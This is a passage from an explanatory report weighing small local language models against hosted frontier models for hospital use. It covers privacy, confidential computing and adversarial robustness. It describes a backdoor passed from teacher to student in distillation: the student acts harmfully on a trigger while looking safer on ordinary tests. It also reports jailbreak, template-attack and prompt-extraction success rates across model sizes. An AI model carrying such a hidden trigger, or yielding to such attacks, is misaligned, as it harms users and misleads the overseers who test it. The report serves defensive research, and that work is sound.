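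- *DP-RFT* (2026) trains the model with noisy votes calculated from the private records, which the model itself never receives.
- *EPSVec* (2026) summarizes the private dataset in one noisy vector and uses it to steer the model's writing. Since the vector already satisfies DP, generating more text with it costs no additional privacy.

It is less certain whether the student learns anything new from such text. Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ContinuousBench*, using invented creatures and recent news that the models couldn't already know about. Their main tests used facts that appeared in roughly 200 or more records, so satisfying DP didn't require hiding them. The same pretrained model wrote the synthetic text and then learned from it, which ruled out help from a stronger teacher. The model learned much of the new knowledge from synthetic text written without DP, but generally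 failed to do so from the DP versions, even at ε = 100, which is a very weak guarantee.

Earlier tests were more encouraging, but Liu and colleagues argue that many of them used tasks that modern models can already do, such as judging whether a film review is positive. A hospital might still use DP synthetic letters to teach a small model a format or a simple sorting task, but, as with private fine-tuning, it shouldn't expect the letters to teach the model facts about local treatments.

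### Do safety and security properties pass to the student?

A student model can pick up behaviour that does not appear in its training text. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students fine-tuned only on the numbers sometimes also showed a preference for cats. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B.

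Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student started from the same model or closely matched ones. They explain that when the starting weights are the same, a small training step toward any of the teacher's outputs also tends to move the student's other behaviour toward the teacher's. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, so other kinds of fine-tuning may not produce it. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the GPT results are hard to check.

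This effect is less likely when a developer distils a large model into a much smaller one, because the two usually start from different weights. A fondness for cats is also much simpler than a patient's record. The experiment still shows a weakness in filtering, because someone checking the numbers for references to cats would have found nothing to remove.

An attacker can also deliberately pass a backdoor from teacher to student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which both the teacher and some of the distillation prompts were compromised. A clean student learned to behave harmfully when a prompt contained the trigger. Without the trigger, it refused harmful requests more often than before, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. Limiting how strongly the teacher's probabilities could influence the student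 delayed the transfer in some tests but didn't reliably prevent it. The survey notes that the experiment isn't evidence that backdoors arise when the teacher and prompts are clean.

Ordinary refusals can survive distillation, but whether they do probably depends on the prompts used. If a hospital distils a model using only routine letters, the student gets few examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request or resisting a disguised one. The hospital should test the student directly rather than rely on the teacher's safety results.

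Distillation can also help remove unwanted abilities. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", further training meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, but a few steps of fine-tuning can often bring the knowledge back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a student with random starting weights to imitate a model that had been through unlearning. The student acquired the wanted abilities but not the unwanted ones. The researchers also developed a version in which the student starts as a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. This version made unlearning more robust on a benchmark of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction.

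Removing a broad ability is different from removing one patient's record. If unlearning leaves traces of the record in the teacher's predictions, distillation could pass them on to the student, as it did with the parrot.

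## Does running a small model locally keep users' data private?

When a doctor asks a model about a patient, the model receives that patient's details, even if it has memorized no medical records. If the model runs on the hospital's own machine, those details don't have to go to an outside company. This protection comes from where the model runs, so a large model in the same place would provide it too. A small model helps mainly by making local hardware affordable. With either model, the hospital has to secure the machine itself.

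### One clinical note, two systems

Suppose a doctor pastes a clinical note into a chat window and asks for a list of the patient's medications and allergies. The table shows what happens to the note in a typical version of each system.

| | Frontier model on a provider's servers | Small model on the hospital's server |
|---|---|---|
| Who could see it on the doctor's computer | The doctor and anyone who breaks into the computer | The same people |
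| Who could see it on the way | Nobody while it is encrypted, then the provider's front-end servers | Hospital network staff, unless the hospital encrypts the connection |
| Who could see it during processing | Provider staff with high-level access | Hospital staff with high-level access |
| Who could see stored copies | The provider, its abuse reviewers, intruders and sometimes courts | The hospital, intruders and sometimes courts |
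| How long copies last | As long as the contract, the provider's settings and the law allow | As long as the hospital's settings and the law allow |
| What governs it | Health-privacy law and a contract with the provider | Health-privacy law and the hospital's own rules |

Encryption protects the note on its way to the provider, but the provider must decrypt it before the model can process it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024) lists several ways an ordinary cloud service can expose decrypted data, which Apple's own system is meant to avoid. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, often decrypts them first and might record thousands while engineers investigate a fault. An administrator backing up a server during an outage could accidentally copy users' data. Criminals also try to steal administrators' passwords to get the same access. A careless hospital can expose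 notes in all of these ways in its own data centre, but only those of its own patients.

Courts can demand stored text too. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post from late 2025, the New York Times' copyright lawsuit compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. A court can demand a hospital's logs, but the hospital receives the demand itself and can contest it.

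The US health-privacy law HIPAA generally requires a hospital to sign a "business associate agreement" with any outside company that handles patients' data on its behalf. EU law requires a similar data-processing contract. A hospital that runs the model itself doesn't need such a contract with a model provider, but both laws still require it to protect patients' data.

### What small size contributes

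The University Hospital Bonn keeps its doctors' queries in-house with a 671-billion-parameter model, while anyone who uses GPT-4o mini sends their text to OpenAI, however small that model is.

Large models need much more hardware than small ones, however. *Privacy vs Power*, from the research company Galois, describes an intern's attempt to use local models on a government project with classified information. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 took up about 400 gigabytes with its parameters compressed to about four bits each. That would fill at least five 80-gigabyte graphics cards, each costing $10,000 or more, and the text would need additional memory. By the intern's rule of thumb, a compressed model needs half to two-thirds of a gigabyte per billion parameters, so an 8-billion-parameter model would need 4 to 5.3 gigabytes, which fits on many laptops.

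Cloud providers can charge little for access to a large model because they share the hardware among many customers. A hospital that buys its own hardware pays for it even when no one is using the model.

The cheaper model may not perform well enough. On the Galois project in 2025, local models made mistakes in code and struggled to follow instructions, and even those with 70 billion parameters could not read text in diagrams. The team concluded that supervising a local model took at least as long as writing the code by hand. Small models have improved since then, but a hospital should include the staff time spent on corrections when it compares costs.

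### How accurate are local models on clinical notes?

*Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (Chuang, Mody and colleagues, May 2026) measured this on a task close to the doctor's request. Ten local models extracted 19 kinds of information from dental notes, including medications, allergies and existing illnesses. The researchers used 200 notes to develop instructions and train the models, then tested them on another 1,000 that dentists had annotated.

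Each model wrote and revised its own instructions, so the team didn't need an outside model for that either. The team then fine-tuned the models on the annotated notes. Models that did well enough went through a second stage of training, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favor the correct annotation over its earlier mistake.

The table shows six of the ten. Precision is the share of extracted items that were correct, recall is the share of the dentists' items that the model found, and F1 combines the two. The last three columns give results after each model's final stage of training.

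| Model | Parameters | F1 with instructions only | F1 after training | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 0.780 | 0.864 | 0.948 | 0.794 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.620 | 0.806 | 0.948 | 0.701 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.925 | 0.705 |
| OLMo 2 | 7 billion | 0.429 | 0.714 | 0.799 | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 0.326 | 0.511 | 0.449 | 0.592 |
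| Mistral Small | 22 billion | 0.365 | 0.492 | 0.405 | 0.628 |

Larger models did better within the Qwen and Llama families, but the 22-billion-parameter Mistral did worse than a 3-billion-parameter Llama. A 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's score fell from 0.604 to 0.020 in the second stage of training because the model then extracted almost nothing.

Even the best model missed about a fifth of the items, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama missed 30%. The two best models sometimes made errors that would matter a great deal to the doctor, such as confusing a drug the patient was allergic to with one the patient was taking, or a relative's disease with the patient's own. A doctor could use such a list as a starting point, but would still have to read the note.

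Chuang and colleagues did not test a frontier model, so their study can't show how much accuracy the hospital gives up by staying local. The loss may be small on some narrow tasks, since a small fine-tuned model matched a leading hosted one in the radiology study mentioned at the start. Chuang and colleagues write that the notes could not leave the institution, but they acknowledge that outside processing is possible with institutional review and suitable contracts. They also fine-tuned their model on real notes, which creates a risk of memorization.

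### Can a provider promise not to keep the note?

A cloud provider can address the concern about stored copies with a zero-retention agreement, promising not to keep prompts or answers once it has replied. If it keeps that promise, there are no old chats for a later intruder to steal or a court to demand. The hospital should read the exceptions closely, especially any that let the provider keep chats for human review when it suspects abuse.

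The agreement doesn't stop the provider from reading the note during processing, and the hospital can't easily check that the provider is honouring it. Apple points out that a routine software update could start logging sensitive text without outside researchers being able to detect it. The hospital could sue for breach of contract only if it found out about the breach.

### How attested hardware works

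Confidential computing replaces some of these promises with technical barriers. The provider processes the note in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that the rest of the machine and its administrators can't read. Before sending anything, the user's device requests remote attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the software it is running. It includes a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.

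Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for the model on a phone or computer, works roughly like this:

1. The device asks for servers that are ready to take a request. The load balancer picks some without knowing who the user is.
2. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its software fingerprint with a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove or change them without detection.
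3. The device encrypts the request so that only those servers can read it, and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the device's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is legitimate without identifying the user.
4. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. The server has no remote login or general-purpose logging, and every restart erases the keys to its stored data.

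Apple also publishes the server software so researchers can check whether it does what the company promises. An attacker who takes over one server can read only a small part of the traffic and can't route a particular person's requests to that server.

Google launched a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company runs its latest Gemini models on the system, discards users' data when each session ends, and gives administrators no access, even in an emergency. Google's own chips run the models, and AMD processors provide enclaves for the surrounding services.

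Apple's and Google's systems differ mainly in who checks the attestation. An Apple device itself compares the server's fingerprint with the public log. In Google's system, the phone encrypts the request with a public key, and one internal Google service holds the matching private key. That service decrypts only for a server with an authorization token, which another internal service issues after checking the server's attestation. The user therefore depends on Google's internal checks. At launch, Google published fingerprints of its server software, but outsiders could not yet inspect the attestation evidence, which Google planned to allow in a later release.

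### What trust remains?

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its system. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) report in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, but that Google as an organization could still choose to expose their data. They consider this unavoidable because the chips have to work on readable text, and whoever designs them could build in a way to copy it. Methods for computing on encrypted data are many orders of magnitude too slow for a modern AI model.

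The review took 100 person-days and left out AMD's enclave technology and the phone apps. It found a weakness in the relay that might let an attacker identify users from the timing of their requests. Anderson and colleagues rated this hard to exploit, and Google replied that the number of users on the system makes it difficult to match requests to people.

Meta's comparable system for WhatsApp had more serious problems. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high severity. One was that the system accepted old attestations, so an attacker who had extracted a server's key could have kept using its old attestation to impersonate the server. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* reports that Meta has since fixed this.

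Attackers with physical access to the hardware are harder to stop. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used less than $1,000 of equipment to place a device between a server's processor and its memory. The memory encryption turns the same data at the same location into the same scrambled text each time, so the researchers could gradually work out what it stood for. They extracted keys used to sign attestations, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a secure one.

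AMD doesn't plan to fix its enclaves' vulnerability to DDR5 memory bus interposition. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD explains that the enclaves aren't designed to resist physical attacks, and Intel (2025) takes the same position. The attacker needs physical access to the server, so the cloud company's building security matters as much as its encryption.

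In June 2026 Apple began running some requests in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA graphics processors and Intel processors. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extra precautions, such as a tamper-evident record of every machine in the system. Where a compromised component could leak users' data, the attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. Apple still controls the software, and planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

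Even a perfect enclave protects the note only from people outside it. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) observes that Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing when a model answers questions, but not if Apple also trains on them, because training stores information in the weights. Abuse monitoring is another exception. OpenAI has described a future system in which no one, including OpenAI, could read users' data, except that serious cases might go to a small team of human reviewers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* asks what would stop a company from widening the definition of a serious case.

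Apple and Google built these systems mainly for features on their customers' own devices. A hospital that wants the same protection for a clinical application needs a cloud service that offers attested hardware, and staff who can check the attestation.

### Removing names before asking

A hospital can also use a small local model to keep identifying details away from a frontier model. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach on real ChatGPT conversations that people had agreed to share. The local model reads the full query and writes a new prompt without the private details. The hosted model answers that prompt, and the local model combines the answer with the original query.

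One user, for example, wanted a formal email about a job application to a named company in a named city. The local model sent the hosted one a request for a formal email to "the Human Resources department of a company", leaving the user's machine to add the missing details.

The researchers tested the design on 237 queries, with GPT-4o mini as the hosted model. Another language model judged whether each final answer was at least as good as the one the user had originally received from ChatGPT. Leakage is the average share of a query's private items that appeared in the outgoing prompt.

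| Method | Answers at least as good | Private items exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Send the whole query to GPT-4o mini | 88.2% | 100% |
| Black out private items, then send it | 77.2% | 0% |
| PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 81.5% | 0% |

Rewriting the query worked much better than blacking out details. But the local model on its own exposed nothing and scored only four percentage points lower than PAPILLON, a difference of nine or ten answers out of 237. Even that difference is uncertain, because human readers agreed with the automated judge only about two-thirds of the time. Using a stronger hosted model, GPT-4 Turbo, raised PAPILLON's score only to 87.4%, compared with the 91.0% that GPT-4 Turbo scored when it received the whole query.

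The zero leakage score for redaction is also less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers counted as private only the items a language model had redacted from each query. The redacted version therefore could not leak any of them. Neither that score nor PAPILLON's counts private details the redaction missed.

Private details are harder to hide in a clinical note than in a job application, because the diagnosis may be the most sensitive detail and the frontier model usually needs it to answer. A rare disease, an age and a date of surgery can identify someone without a name. Li, Raghuram and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only explicit details such as names and companies, and that medical conditions are harder to find and remove. Their local model also sometimes left out information that the hosted model needed, or added details that didn't fit the request, and it once turned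 a request to rewrite an email into a question about cheap transport.

### Sending out only the hard cases

In another mixed design, the local model answers routine requests and passes difficult ones to a larger model or a person. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a way to decide when this is worthwhile. They score a system by

value = U − λ × C

where U is the expected benefit of the requests it completes correctly, C is the cost of computing, retries, human review and any failures that have a price, and λ converts cost into the same units as benefit. Before comparing scores, the hospital rules out any system that sends more private data outside than it permits. A better answer can't compensate for breaking that limit. Abbas and colleagues apply the same rule to severe clinical errors, so the hospital can't treat a dangerous mistake as just another cost. The proposal is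 a method of accounting, and they did not test it on a working system.

This design can be less private than the share of notes handled locally suggests. Suppose a local model handles 9,500 of 10,000 notes and sends the other 500 to a frontier provider. The provider sees only 5% of the notes, but they are likely to include the rare diseases, unusual drug combinations and contradictory histories. Those patients are often the easiest to identify, and removing the unusual details may remove the information the question depends on.

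The hospital can avoid this by sending hard cases to one of its own clinicians. Abbas and colleagues recommend that an offline clinical assistant do this and refuse to answer when its uncertainty is too high. They also warn that a perfectly private model can be dangerous if its medical information is out of date. The design works only if the system can identify hard cases, because a model that lists an allergy as a current medication with high confidence won't send the case to a clinician.

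### What can go wrong on the hospital's own machines?

A hospital that runs its own model also takes over security work that a provider would otherwise do. Software for running models locally often requires no password because its developers expect only programs on the same computer to use it. If an administrator opens that software to the network so that colleagues can share it, anyone who can reach the machine may be able to use the model.

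Even a machine that accepts no outside connections can be vulnerable. In 2024, NCC Group published an advisory on a "DNS rebinding" attack against Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. A user opens a malicious web page, and the attacker then changes the page's domain name to point to the user's own computer. The browser treats the local program as part of the same website and lets the page send commands to the program. A software update can fix this kind of flaw, but the hospital has to install it on every machine, while a cloud provider can update its servers for all its customers at once.

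Laptops can also be lost or stolen, and saved chats, copied notes and temporary files can remain on the disk after the doctor closes the program. Disk encryption protects these files if the thief doesn't have the password and the laptop is locked or switched off. Apple argues that keeping data on separate devices prevents a single break-in from exposing everyone. The hospital loses that advantage if it puts one model on a central server and keeps all its doctors' chats there, although it then has only one machine to guard and update.

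A stolen laptop may also contain the model, which puts patients' records at risk if the hospital used them for fine-tuning. Small models are easier to steal because a compressed 8-billion-parameter model fits on an ordinary USB stick. In a confidential cloud, the owner can encrypt the weights so they are readable only inside the enclave. A hospital can reduce the risk by keeping fine-tuned weights on a guarded server and giving laptops access only to the model's answers.

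### Are larger models more discreet?

A model can also reveal confidential information in its answers, wherever it runs. If a hospital's AI assistant has a patient's whole file and drafts a letter to the patient's employer, it needs to leave out the diagnosis. Attackers can cause such disclosures through prompt injection, but a model may also make them without an attack.

The PAPILLON experiments tested something similar, because each local model had to decide which details to leave out of a message to an outsider. The researchers first gave every model the same basic instructions, then used software to search for better ones for each model.

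| Local model | Parameters | Private items exposed, basic instructions | Private items exposed, improved instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 27.8% | 39.3% |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 23.8% | 24.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 7 billion | 36.9% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 30.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 17.4% | 7.5% |
| Mistral Small | 22 billion | 30.3% | 27.4% |

The two smallest models exposed more private details with the new instructions, perhaps because the search also rewarded better answers. Among the others, size didn't reliably predict how much a model exposed. The largest model exposed more than three times as much as the best 8-billion-parameter one, and two Llama models of the same size differed almost as much. Mistral Small protected people's names better than nationalities and company names. It also protected private details less well when they weren't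 about the user, for example when someone asked it to translate a text about another person. This would matter for doctors, whose questions are nearly always about someone else.

These models all date from 2024 and none was a frontier generalist, so the results don't show whether today's largest models disclose less private information. A hospital would have to test its own model with its own instructions. It can also limit what the assistant could disclose by giving it only the parts of the file that the letter requires.

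## Are larger models harder to fool with manipulated inputs?

Larger models are sometimes harder to fool with manipulated inputs, but size alone doesn't reliably protect them. Training a model to resist attacks helps more dependably, and developers can do that with small models too. Even a small model running on a hospital's own server can receive text from outsiders. If it filters the hospital's email, for example, any spammer can send it a message.

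### Spam filters and adversarial training

A spam filter estimates the probability that an email is spam. By adding a short string that a human reader would ignore, a spammer can lower that estimate enough for an advertisement to get through. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. A spammer with a copy of the filter's weights can use its gradients to guide the search for a suitable string.

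The usual defence is adversarial training. The developer attacks the filter, labels the altered emails correctly as spam, and trains the filter on them. The retrained filter will have other weaknesses, so the developer repeats the process. In mathematical terms, the developer looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [max over t in T of loss(θ, t(x), y)]

x is an email, y is its correct label, and T is the set of changes to the email that don't affect its correct label. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change that causes the largest error, and the outer minimum is the training. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer can't know all the changes in T in advance, so attackers may find one that the training missed.

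### Size without adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of model size. They used Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. For each classification task, they fine-tuned the models on 20,000 examples and then attacked them, mostly by adding a short string to the end of the text. The table shows the Pythia models' lowest accuracy across repeated training runs, before any attack.

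| Task | Smallest Pythia | Largest Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |
| Do two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Which of two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |

These classifiers are similar to the small specialists that organizations use. Each is an open-weight model fine-tuned for one job, on about as many records as the Munich hospital had discharge summaries. However, the strongest attack used the classifier's own weights, and a real spammer might have only the weights of the published model before it was fine-tuned.

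A weak model makes mistakes even without an attacker, so Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model classified the original text correctly and the altered version incorrectly. On spam, the largest model was about 1,500 times the size of the smallest, but the two were almost equally accurate on ordinary emails. Any large difference between them under attack must therefore come from something that an ordinary accuracy test doesn't measure.

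Larger Pythia models were often harder to fool, but not on every task. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. The larger model was also more accurate on ordinary reviews, so part of its advantage may come from understanding the task better. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against the model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no apparent difference when the models compared the lengths of words. (The team used stronger attacks on some tasks than on others, so the percentages aren't comparable between tasks.)

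Qwen2.5 showed a weaker pattern. Its larger models seemed harder to fool on film reviews and harmlessness judgments, but not on spam. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training dataset reduced the differences between its model sizes. The Qwen2.5 models also covered a narrower range of sizes.

An attacker who spends more on computing can expect steady progress against a model of any size. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship by

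p ÷ (1 − p) = c × k^a

where p is the attack success rate, k is the computing power spent on the attack, and c and a are constants fitted to each model. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 10% of the time. Spending 100 times as much multiplies the odds by ten, from 1 to 9 up to 10 to 9, and the success rate rises to about 53%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra spending helped the attacker less, but one of the attacks on spam filters showed the reverse.

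### Adversarial training at different sizes

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers to resist attacks. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and the ordinary data. On several tasks, the attacks' success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With more training, it fell below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved.

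Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but each round took more computing power. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) reanalysed the Pythia data to estimate the computing power and number of examples needed to bring attack success below 10%. For a model with N parameters, the computing power grew roughly in proportion to N^0.60, while the number of examples fell in proportion to N^(−0.42). A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing power (between 2.6 and 6 times, given the uncertainty) but 62% fewer examples.

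How much the cost of adversarial training matters depends on who is paying. For a company that trains its own models, adversarial training is a smaller share of the total cost for larger models, because its cost grows more slowly than that of pretraining. A hospital that downloads a pretrained model pays only for the adversarial training, which is cheaper for a small model. But if the hospital has people write the attacks by hand, a larger model could save more money than it adds in computing costs, because it needs fewer examples.

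Larger models had a clearer advantage when the attack differed from the one used in training. Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against strings at the end of the text, then tested them with the string 90% of the way through. The larger Pythia spam filters kept most of their resistance, while some smaller ones improved slowly or stopped improving as training continued. When the string came at the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect any model. A spammer could easily move the string, so a hospital should test its filter against kinds of attack that weren't in its training.

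Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found a similar problem in models that score text, such as those that rank search results. Training against one kind of attack often gave poor protection against others. Training against several kinds together worked better and also improved the models' ordinary performance. Resistance to attacks didn't rise steadily with model size between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model can look much more secure than it is if the test gives the attacker too few attempts.

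### Who gains when both sides spend more?

To compare attack with defence, Howe and colleagues measured how much computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. If the developer spends D on this training, the cost of attacking one email, A, grows approximately as

A ∝ D^s

In the main comparison on spam, s was below 1 for every model size, meaning that the compute an attacker needed grew more slowly than the compute spent on training. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would increase the compute the attacker needs by only about 41%. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacker would benefit more.

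This shows how the costs grow, but not which is larger. The developer pays for the training once, while the attacker in this calculation pays for each email. Even a modest cost per email might be too high for a spammer who sends a million different emails, but probably not for someone trying to get one fraudulent invoice past the filter.

The attacker's advantage also narrowed as models got larger, probably partly because these attacks have to run the model, and running a larger model takes more computing power. If the trend continued beyond the sizes tested, attacks would eventually need more computing power than defence. But the largest Pythia model tested had 11.6 billion parameters, and an attacker may find a method that needs less computing power. These results are therefore weak evidence that today's frontier models have reached that point.

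### Chatbots that refuse harmful requests

In Howe and colleagues' seventh task, Qwen2.5 chat models had to refuse harmful requests, and the larger models consistently resisted attacks better. Unlike the classifiers, these models had already received safety training from their developer. Howe and colleagues think larger models may have learned more from it, as they did from each round of adversarial training. Even before any attack, the smallest model refused only 55.6% of the harmful requests, compared with 98.1% for the largest.

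The benefit of size also depends on the attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much computation two kinds of attack needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. One used gradients to search for a string, and the other inserted the request into a prewritten template. The table shows computation in trillions of arithmetic operations per request and the success rate after at most ten steps.

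| Qwen2.5 chat model | Gradient search: operations | Gradient search: success | Ready-made wording: operations | Ready-made wording: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient search needed 20 times as much compute against a model about 15 times larger. Much of that increase probably came from running a larger model, although the lower success rate shows that the 7-billion-parameter model was also harder to fool. The ready-made wording still worked against it 94% of the time. Most attackers would presumably try that wording first because it takes less compute, so the larger size gave little protection in practice.

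Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested four versions of an 8-billion-parameter model from successive stages of its training. All the later versions were more secure than the original pretrained model, but the final version was not the most secure. An organization that fine-tunes a model should therefore test the version it plans to use and not assume the latest training improved its security.

Size looks like an even less reliable predictor of security when models come from different developers. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time against Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters and 18.4% of the time against Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, but 62.0% of the time against a Mistral model with 7 billion. Across seven models, larger ones tended to be more secure, but the trend could easily have been due to chance.

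In the same experiments, reminding the model in each prompt to behave responsibly lowered attack success from 50% to 10% for Mistral and from 45% to 5% for Llama 3.1. Adding the reminder takes almost no effort, but the test used only 20 attack prompts per model and did not measure whether the reminder also made the models refuse harmless requests.

### Larger vision models

Image classifiers seem to show a much steadier benefit from size. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 models on images with changed colours, overlaid shapes, unexpected objects and other alterations. They fitted this formula to the average attack success rate, in percent:

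success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log₁₀(parameters)

The predicted rate is about 34% for a model with 100 million parameters and 21% for one with a billion. It falls by about 13 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size.

However, the models came from different developers, who used different data and training methods. The larger models had generally been trained on more images, with a correlation of 0.59 between model size and number of images. A buyer therefore can't tell from these results whether larger models resist attacks better because they have more parameters or because they were trained better.

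Zimmerli and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with another formula, which attributed 12.5 points to each tenfold increase in parameters and only 0.5 to each tenfold increase in data. This formula accounts for the number of images but not their quality, the model's design or its training method. Swinv2-L, which has 198 million parameters, had a success rate of 16.8%, while the first formula predicts about 30% for a model of that size. The most secure model was trained on 142 million carefully selected images, and others trained on about 155 times as many were almost as secure.

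Larger models did do better within the DINOv2 family, where all the models learned from the same collection of images. This is stronger evidence for an effect of size than the comparison of all 36 models, but it covers only four. The attacks also didn't use gradients, so they tested how well the models handled strange images more than how well they withstood an attacker who had their weights.

Adversarial training could again compensate for small size, at least against the kind of attack used in training. Zimmerli and colleagues trained a model with 25.6 million parameters on images partly covered by geometric shapes. It came close to human accuracy on similar images and generalized to new arrangements of the shapes, but not to new colours.

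### More time to reason

A developer can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, early reasoning models that write out intermediate steps. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks.

In one test, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked section of text, where an attacker tried to make it give a wrong answer. The attack's success rate often fell close to zero as the model reasoned for longer. Sometimes the rate rose at first, apparently because a model with very little time to reason couldn't follow the attacker's pattern either.

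The benefit was much less clear when the rules were ambiguous. Attackers could often rewrite a harmful request so that answering it no longer clearly broke OpenAI's policies, and longer reasoning did little to stop this. Human testers did find o1-preview harder to break at the highest reasoning level, where they needed an average of 22.6 attempts, compared with 11.0 at the lowest, though the three levels between showed no steady improvement.

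Smaller models can also resist some attacks better when they reason for longer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. With a reasoning limit of 100 tokens, a 32-billion-parameter model resisted about 60% of attempts to extract a secret from its instructions. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, it resisted about 80%. Longer reasoning also helped models ignore instructions planted in documents, but it made little difference to how often they refused harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter model refused about 70% of these at every limit.

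The gain can turn into a loss if attackers can read the reasoning, because the model may write the secret there while deciding not to reveal it. Suppose each token has an independent chance q of exposing the secret. The chance of exposure somewhere in L tokens is then

1 − (1 − q)^L

If q is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real tokens aren't independent, but Wu and colleagues also found in their experiments that the chance rises with the number of tokens. A hospital that runs its own reasoning model should therefore hide the intermediate text from outside users.

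Studies from 2026 give more reasons for caution:

- Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, could often predict whether a model would refuse from its internal state before it had written any reasoning. Turning reasoning on didn't improve both sides of the problem in any of the four models they studied. Three became more willing to answer both harmful and harmless requests, and the fourth refused more of both.
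- *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that longer reasoning increased attack success in three sizes of DeepSeek-R1. Attacks succeeded least often with reasoning switched off.
- In *RAPO* (2026), models that successfully refused had spent a larger share of their reasoning on safety. This suggests that the content of the reasoning matters as well as its length.
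- Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, put nine frontier reasoning models under pressure to change their answers over several messages. Most did significantly better than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked against all of them.
- Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, tested models that save computing power by reasoning in compressed numbers instead of text. These were generally easier to fool, so a cheaper form of reasoning may give less protection.

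### Reasoning, size and training together

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared all three factors in models that read images. The models classified altered pictures with and without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Adversarial training | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | None | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | Some | 56.0 | 65.5 |
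| Delta2-LLaVA | Extensive | 62.0 | 73.0 |
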